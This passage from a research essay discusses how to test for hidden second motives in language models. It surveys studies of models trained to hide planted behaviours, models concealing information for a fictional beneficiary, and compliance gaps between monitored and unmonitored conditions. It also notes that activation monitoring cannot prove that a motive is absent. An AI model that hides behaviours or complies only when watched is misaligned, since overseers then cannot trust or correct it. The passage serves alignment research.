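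Several recent experiments supply parts of such a test. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have a range of planted behaviours and are trained not to confess to them when asked directly. It was built to compare tools for discovering these behaviours, but models made in the same way could be the starting point for the test. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) ablated neurons linked to particular objectives in reward models, some trained on one objective and some on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scores answers and does not choose actions, so its objectives are motives only in a loose sense. The experiment also set activations to zero, which may reverse a signal instead of deleting it.

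*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) set two objectives against each other, but did so in the prompt. A fictional character called Alpha could gain if the model concealed something, while the model's own score depended on a separate rule. The model's own score shifted what it preferred to report by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted it by about 1 and 3. When the two objectives conflicted, the preference moved towards the model's own score by about 5 and 8 points.

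Those differences match what the additive design predicts, and neither objective eliminated the other's effect. The match is weak support because it would follow automatically if the separate effects were averages over the same conditions. The comparison was exploratory, and an objective stated in a prompt may work quite differently from one trained into the weights.

Behaviour alone would be a poor guide to which motives are present. In the sales task of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, before reinforcement learning, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was 35 points for the control model and 10 points for the model with the implanted concern. Judging by its written reasoning, the control complied mostly because those were the rules. An investigator who looked only at the gap would have mistaken the control for the schemer.

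Researchers who plant the motives know what to look for, but in an ordinary model they would not. To rule out a second motive there by inspecting the mechanisms, they would need a nearly complete account of the model, which has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's newer work includes monitoring a model's internal activations for misalignment that the model does not put into words. Such monitoring might catch a second motive when it starts to influence the model, but finding nothing would not show that there was no second motive.
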